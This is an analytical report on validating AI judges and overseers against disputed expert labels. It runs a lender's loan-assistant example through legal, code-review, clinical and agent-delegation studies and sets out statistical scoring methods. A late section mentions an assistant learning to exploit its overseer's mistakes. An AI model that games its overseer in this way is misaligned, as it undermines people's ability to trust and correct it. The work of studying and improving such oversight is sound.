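The clearest example of a model agreeing with experts more closely than they agree with each other comes from law exams. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and uses an automatic judge to grade essay answers. The judge takes the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. To test it, three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, and each expert was then left out in turn. The judge was closer than the left-out expert to the mean of the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. With no allowance for the judge's lower cost, it passed the comparison with all three experts, a winning rate of 1.00.

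Setting the allowance to zero made this result much stronger. The experts' average weighted kappa was 0.49. At that level, a judge that gave every answer the same middling score would be about as close to the other two experts' mean as the left-out expert was, and would win about half of the comparisons. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough answers, that judge could pass. The actual judge won 68% to 74%, so it was responding to the quality of the answers.

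Part of the model's advantage may still come from being about as strict as the panel's average. The experts' scores correlated at 0.70, noticeably higher than their kappa, which suggests that much of their disagreement was over how high or low to score in general. A model of average strictness would beat a strict expert who ranked the answers perfectly. Fan and colleagues also used the test to choose among several candidate judges, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. In a separate analysis of four models, they found that the largest gaps between model and human scores came on answers where the experts disagreed more, which are the cases where a lender would most like to know whether to trust the model.

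*BenGER*, by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), applies the test to German law, where grading is known to vary widely. In an experiment it cites, 23 graders scored the same 15 beginners' exams from 0 to 18, and the gap between the highest and lowest grade for an answer averaged 6.47 points. In the paper's own study, five reviewers graded 45 solutions, and three of them reviewed each solution independently. The solutions came in equal numbers from people working alone, people working with AI, and AI systems. Of six AI judges, two from different companies passed the test on human-written solutions. Passing at the usual threshold requires beating at least three of the five reviewers.

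This gives the lender only limited support, because its overseer has to judge text written by AI and the reported pass is for text written by people. The reviewers also averaged only 27 reviews each, even across all 45 solutions, which is fewer than the 30 cases that Calderon and colleagues consider the minimum for the t-test.

In a study of code review, whether the automatic judge passed the alternative annotator test depended on the allowance. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had two software engineers and a technical director label 60 comments that an AI agent had made on proposed code changes. They labeled each comment as finding the known bug, making another valid suggestion or adding nothing useful. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human majority on 71.7% of the comments. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on between 48% and 75%, but the two figures aren't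 directly comparable, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other measures agreement between individuals. In the alternative annotator test, the judge's winning rate was 0 at every allowance up to 0.2, the value suggested for experts, and rose to 67% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.5.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace an individual expert once the cost of experts justifies an allowance of at least 0.3. This allowance is generous. When Calderon and colleagues varied it on their own datasets, nearly every model they examined passed once the allowance exceeded 0.3, so passing at that level hardly distinguishes between models.

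The judge agreed 72% of the time with the developer who agreed most with the other two, more than with either of the others. Pereira and colleagues take this as a sign that it approximates the consensus. Their published figures imply that this developer was in the majority on all 60 comments, so the judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time too. The figures also imply that the judge contradicted the developers on about 12 of the roughly 29 comments where all three agreed, but sided with the majority on about 26 of the 31 where they split. A single agreement rate doesn't show this odd pattern, so a team should check the unanimous cases separately before it lets a judge replace any reviewer.

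The broadest recent evidence is mixed. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. The count rose to 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. But the dataset mattered more than the model, since every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasion.

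One of the datasets, made up of small photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, has correct answers that don't depend on the panel. Individual people label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So when reviewers are mostly right and their mistakes are scattered, agreement with them is a good guide to accuracy. This may not hold for judging whether a loan answer is misleading, because the right answer is much less settled there.

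### When the rules are silent

Answers to the Thai bar examination resemble the lender's contested answers more closely. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI models grade the same 15 essay answers. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay. The examiners largely agreed on two of the three questions (alpha = 0.75), but on the third they agreed less than they would have by chance (alpha = −0.34).

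That question concerned when a company is bound by what its director does. Some candidates reached the right conclusion from a general rule without citing the section on good faith that decides the case. The regulation gives a correct answer 7 or 8 points if the reasoning is good and at most 1 if it is unusable, but it does not specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

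On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and its scores were not consistently in that examiner's range. The pattern held across model sizes, companies and prices. Over all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with one another more closely (alpha of 0.77) than the examiners did (0.36).

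These two alphas show that the models grade more consistently, but not that they grade better. On the contested question, the models agree because nearly all of them applied the same reading of an incomplete rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that developers who select a judge for its agreement with a human panel will reproduce this result, because a judge that applied the minority's reading would score lower and not be selected.

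The evidence is weak because Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified the models on three answers to one question, and only one examiner dissented. Nobody with authority over the regulation has ruled on the omission, so the strict examiner may be wrong. This uncertainty is a problem for the lender because the scores will reverse if a court or regulator later adopts the minority's reading.

Suppose three attorneys label 100 answers and agree on 80. The other 20 depend on an unclear clause. Two attorneys see no violation in those 20, and the third flags them all. The overseer has learned to match the majority on every answer. A year later, a court sides with the third attorney about the clause, and the ruling doesn't affect the other 80 labels.

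| | Score against the majority | Score against the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 100% | 80% |
| Each attorney in the majority | 100% | 80% |
| The dissenting attorney | 80% | 100% |

Before the ruling, the overseer passes the alternative annotator test with a winning rate of 1.00 when the allowance is 0.2. With no allowance, it ties with the two attorneys in the majority and beats only the dissenter, who later proves to be right on every answer. An overseer that always copied the dissenter would also pass with the allowance, because it would tie with every attorney on every answer. Two overseers can therefore both pass the test while giving opposite verdicts on all 20 contested answers.

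More data from the same attorneys would not help. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of reviewers with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the reviewers.

Splitting the panel into groups can at least show whose labels the model fails to match. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when tested against the whole pool of reviewers. When Omar and colleagues tested them against each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed with Latino reviewers. The lender could run the same check with its consumer-protection specialists and its contract lawyers if enough attorneys from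 each group label the same answers.

### Replacing one attorney

If the overseer agrees with the remaining attorneys about as well as a colleague would in a leave-one-out comparison, the lender can let it replace one attorney on further answers of the same kind, under the same policy. This result does not justify replacing the whole panel, because the remaining attorneys supplied the standard that the overseer met. It also provides little evidence of how the overseer would perform on a new loan product or a clause that rarely appeared in the test.

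Replacing even one attorney can make the majority less accurate if the overseer learned from the attorneys who stay. Suppose three attorneys are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the overseer has learned to copy attorney A exactly. It ties with A and beats both B and C, because whenever B or C is outvoted, A and the overseer are in the majority. On 100 answers, it would typically pass with a winning rate of 0.67 and no allowance. But if the lender then replaces B with this overseer, A effectively has two of the three votes and decides every case, so the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%. To prevent this, the lender should run the test with attorneys whose labels it did not use in training.

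Replacing an attorney can also hide disagreement. In the example with the court ruling, swapping the dissenter for the overseer makes the panel unanimous on all 100 answers, so none of the 20 contested answers reaches an adjudicator. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, adding a model raised the panel's agreement, and Omar and colleagues suggest that the model is then a better choice than another person from the same pool. That may be true if the model removed slips, but agreement would also rise if it removed a well-founded dissent. For studies of differing perspectives, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter variant in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. A lender that relies on splits to find unclear clauses has good reason to use this variant, and to keep the attorney who dissents most as a labeler.

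To claim that the overseer is better than an attorney, the lender needs a standard from outside the panel, such as the loan contract, a later ruling, or an authority who decides without knowing who gave which label. On a yes-or-no question, two labellers who agree are either both right or both wrong, so only the answers on which they differ can show which is more accurate. If the overseer and an attorney differ on 20 answers out of 100, the authority has to decide only those 20. The overseer would need to be right on at least 15 of them for its lead to be unlikely to arise by chance.

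## Scoring an overseer when some of the test labels are disputed

The lender will probably have to decide whether to use its overseer before any court or regulator has ruled on the contested answers. It can still test the overseer, as long as it shows how much of the score depends on whose labels count:

1. Keep every attorney's original label, even after someone has settled the case.
2. Report results separately for unanimous cases, split cases and cases with no majority, with the number of cases in each group.
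3. Score the overseer against each attorney as well as against the reference label.
4. Recalculate the score under other defensible labelling rules and state how far it moves.

The lender should choose these rules before it sees any results, or someone will be tempted to pick the most flattering one. It should also keep the overseer's instructions constant. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which changing only an AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

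Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend similar reporting for AI judges of clinical text when clinicians disagree for defensible reasons. The report should show where the AI judge falls within the clinicians' range. If the disagreement is factual, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, one of the clinicians is wrong, and someone should settle the label before scoring.

### The effect of dropping contested cases

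Dropping contested cases usually raises an overseer's score, because overseers tend to match the reference label less often on them, but a deployed overseer would still have to decide such cases. Dropping them can also remove most of the cases the overseer is meant to catch. In the opioid sample, the contract attorneys and the expert disagreed on 101 of 1,000 documents. Removing those would leave only 48 of the 149 documents that either side had marked responsive, and a tool that flagged nothing would be right on 95% of the remaining documents.

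*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes enough detail to measure the effect on ten language models. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about when an AI agent should check with its user before acting. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes to permanently delete a thumbnail. Each model decides whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer-science students independently labelled all the scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7.

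| Agreement with the students' majority | All 149 with a majority | 79 unanimous | 70 split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 79.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 74.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 60.8% | 39.1% |

Dropping the split scenarios would have raised every model's score by 9 to 15 points. It would also have hidden that GPT-5.6 Terra, which beats Qwen by almost 6 points on the unanimous scenarios, trails it by 2.5 points on the split ones.

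A low score on split cases is weak evidence that a model judges them badly. Only two thirds of the students' votes on these cases matched the majority, because one of the three students always dissented. The best model's 62% is not far below that, although the comparison favours the students, whose votes help form the majority. Mistakes on the unanimous scenarios are better evidence of a weakness in the model, unless all three students were wrong.

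The scoring excluded the seven scenarios without a majority, including five in which at least one student had chosen "refuse". The students chose "refuse" 23 times across the whole set, but it was the majority choice in only one scenario, so the scores barely measure whether a model refuses when it should. The seven scenarios could still have been scored on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, since three votes on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority.

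### Scores against each reviewer

Pochampally also scored the models against each student separately, over all 156 scenarios:

| Agreement with | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 65% | 57% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 53% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 39% | 59% |

The ten models ranked in a fairly similar order on each student's labels. The rank correlation was 0.89 between A and B, 0.83 between A and C, and 0.98 between B and C, and the same three models led every time. But the scores varied considerably with the student. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement rate was about 25 percentage points higher with C than with B. With a pass mark of 70%, four models would have passed on C's labels and none on A's or B's.

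A test like this is therefore more useful for choosing between two overseers than for deciding whether either is good enough to deploy. Even the choice is safe only when the gap between their scores is large, because rankings can depend on whose labels are used. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked fourth on A's labels and eighth on C's.

A rule can also score well while ignoring most of the details that should affect its decision. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that checks for certain risk words and for phrases suggesting missing information. It agreed with the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 (19%) of the benchmark's 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The models moved in the expected direction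 in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

Pochampally wrote the rule to make this point after seeing the benchmark, so it doesn't show how well simple rules do in general. The expected direction is also open to dispute, since the students' own votes moved that way in only 20 of the 48 pairs. The lender can avoid that problem by writing pairs its attorneys agree on. Suppose the assistant says that a loan has no early-repayment charge, and the two contracts in a pair are identical except that one contains such a charge. All three attorneys would expect the verdict to change, so an overseer that gives the same verdict on both has failed, whatever its overall score.

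### Who sits on the panel

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives an example of how much one member of a small panel can matter. Afrasyab, a physician whose company funded the study, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four AI models respond. A good response would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question instead of answering confidently. The same four models then judged all the responses. Afrasyab and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the responses without seeing which model had written them or the AI judges' verdicts.

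| | Share of the 50 responses rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Majority of the three | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four AI judges were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the more lenient clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter than that clinician. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may hold different but defensible views about whether to ask for more information first or give conditional advice immediately.

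The majority label does not resolve this, because on a panel of three the third member decides every case on which the two clinicians disagree. Afrasyab notes that the majority label tracks the author's own labels, and the published agreement rates imply that the two are identical on all 50 responses. The clinicians disagreed on 13 responses, and Afrasyab sided with the stricter one on 10 of them. The majority's approval rate could have ranged from 48%, if the third member had rejected all 13, to 74%, if the third member had approved them all. Depending on the third member's labels, GPT-5.5 could have looked anywhere from 10 to 36 points too lenient, and Grok anywhere from 8 points too strict to 18 points too lenient.

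Afrasyab disclosed the conflict of interest, used the two independent clinicians as the main references and released everyone's labels. The sample is small, and some of the responses may not suit the question. Afrasyab audited the 33 distinct prompts behind the responses and found that 14 were still answerable after the cut, so a confident reply may sometimes have been reasonable.

The lender should therefore keep anyone who built the overseer, or who gains if the assistant launches on time, off the panel that tests the overseer. It should also report how often each attorney was in the minority. An attorney who was never in the minority has in effect written the reference labels alone, as one developer did in the code-review study by Pereira and colleagues.

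### Trying other labelling rules

The choice of reference also affects which overseer looks best. Of the several ways Afrasyab compared of combining the four AI judges, requiring all four to approve a response gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter clinician, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.5 alone. With the more lenient clinician, the four-judge rule scored 0.38 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.40. The uncertainty intervals are wide, but a team using only the stricter clinician's labels would have had a much stronger case for the four-judge rule. The shift is even larger in the opioid study, where RAL's score rises from 64% to about 97% if the attorneys' labels replace the expert's.

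The lender could score its overseer against the majority, against a rule that counts any attorney's objection as a violation, and against the rulings of the head of compliance. If the overseer passes under all three, the lender can make its decision without settling the disputes. If it passes under only one, someone with authority has to decide whether that is the right rule.

Some disputes arise because the labelling form allows only one verdict. Two attorneys who agree that both verdicts are defensible may still choose different ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, finds that validating AI judges on such forced choices can lead a team to select a much worse judge than the best one available. The lender could let its attorneys mark every verdict they would accept, and count the overseer as wrong only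 when it gives a verdict they did not mark.

### Scoring a probability against the votes

If the overseer gives a probability of a violation instead of a verdict, the lender can compare it with the attorneys' votes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the overseer's probability *q* and the share *p* of attorneys who found a violation:

$$B = (q-p)^2$$

The log score is the cross-entropy loss used earlier for training on soft labels. Lower is better for both. On the early-repayment answer, where two of the three attorneys found a violation, two overseers might score as follows:

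| Overseer's probability | Brier, against the majority | Brier, against the votes | Log, against the majority | Log, against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

The confident overseer scores better than the hesitant one against the majority label, but worse against the reviewers' votes. The log score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score does, and it becomes infinite if an overseer gives a probability of 1 to an answer that any reviewer disagreed with. The Brier score is therefore easier to use when an overseer sometimes gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

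Some teams instead average the squared error over the individual votes. This adds *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.22 here, to every overseer's score, so the ranking stays the same. Published Brier scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

Scoring an overseer against the split of votes can reward inconsistency. Pochampally ran each model five times per scenario and compared how often it gave each answer with how the students voted. Qwen ranked seventh of ten on agreement with the majority but third on the Brier score, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on only 53% of scenarios, compared with 92% for Sonnet, and spreading its answers out probably improved its Brier score. Across the ten models, answers were about as stable on split scenarios as on unanimous ones, so the variation shows little sign of tracking the students' disagreement.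 Reporting the Brier score separately for unanimous cases would help expose an overseer that is unsure about everything.

Three votes also make a noisy target. If 80% of all attorneys would find a violation and the overseer predicts exactly 0.80, its expected Brier score against the vote share of three randomly chosen attorneys is still 0.8 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.053. With twelve attorneys it falls to 0.013. Small score differences between overseers may therefore be due to sampling noise when the panel has only three attorneys.

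### A range instead of a single score

Even when the overseer gives plain verdicts, the lender can account for label uncertainty in the score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, by Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, which addresses this problem. One approach is to repeatedly draw a plausible correct label for each case, score the overseer against each set of labels, and report the average and spread of the scores.

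Suppose the attorneys agree on 80 of 100 answers and split two to one on the other 20. The overseer matches them on 76 of the 80 and sides with the majority on 15 of the 20, so its score against the majority is 91%. If each attorney's view is equally likely to be right, the overseer's expected number of correct split answers is 15 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or 11.7, which lowers its expected score to 88%. If the 20 disputes are unrelated, about 95% of the simulated scores fall between 84% and 92%.

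If all 20 disputed answers depend on the same clause, one ruling could settle them together. The score would then be either 91%, if the authority sided with the majority, or 81%, if it sided with the dissenter. The lender should therefore draw one outcome per disputed clause rather than one per answer. The range also treats the 80 unanimous labels as certain, although some may be wrong.

### How many cases need several reviewers

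Before planning a large test, the lender should have its attorneys label a small pilot set to find out whether they share a standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which includes a pilot in astronomy, human reviewers agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. AI models agreed with one another much more, at about 0.6, but the paper concludes that no judge can be validated when people agree so little. It recommends measuring human agreement before scoring any judge. Omar and colleagues recommend their replacement test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and about 100 cases are often enough for that test.

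A hundred cases may be enough to decide whether a model can replace one attorney, but few of them will be contested. If 20% are contested and the overseer agrees with the majority on 60% of those, the margin of error on that 60% is about 21 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 92 contested answers, which means having three attorneys each label 460 answers, for 1,380 labels in total. Calling in the third attorney only to break ties would take more labels here. The first two attorneys would miss a third of the contested answers, because they agree whenever the third is the dissenter, so the lender would need about 690 answers and 1,470 labels to find 92 contested ones.

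The best way to divide a fixed number of labels among cases depends on what the score measures. The Decoder reports that many cases with a few reviewers each work best for measuring agreement with the majority, while measuring the full spread of opinion requires fewer cases with many more reviewers each. The lender could have three attorneys label each of several hundred answers. If it also wants to test predicted vote shares, it could bring in outside attorneys so that a dozen people label each answer in a smaller set.

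The answers that people label should be a random sample. Because violations are rare, a second sample of high-risk answers will probably be useful too, and Abou Mrad and colleagues advise reporting the two separately. Combining a few human labels with many from an AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this only when people agree substantially with one another, so it is least suitable where the standard is in dispute.

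### Testing the overseer's labels as training data

An overseer that scores well on existing answers may still be a poor source of training labels, because an assistant trained on them can learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical study in which AI judges using a rubric preferred a model trained on rubric scores, while judges without the rubric rated its answers lower for factual correctness.

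They therefore propose a further test of any claim that an AI judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels without material loss. A team trains one model on the judge's labels and another on labels from clinicians or independent adjudication. Both use the same starting model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing budget, and the team evaluates them under the same conditions. The model trained on the judge's labels passes if it performs no worse than the other model, or worse only by a margin the team can justify clinically.

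The lender could train two versions of its assistant in this way and have attorneys compare the two versions' answers to new questions without knowing which version wrote which answer. These attorneys should not have supplied any of the training labels. If the overseer learned from the lender's own three attorneys, both versions may omit early-repayment charges, and those attorneys would miss the omission in both.

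The test needs a large sample. If 5% of each version's answers are violations and the lender wants to rule out an increase of 2 percentage points, it would need about 1,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of passing when the two are equally good, although using the same questions for both may reduce the number. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no published study of a clinical model that had made this comparison prospectively with clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest, ClinAlign, compared rubrics revised by physicians with automatically drafted ones, but only on benchmarks. A lender that buys its assistant from a vendor cannot train the second version. It can compare the product with its current way of answering customers, but it won't learn how much the source of the training labels mattered.
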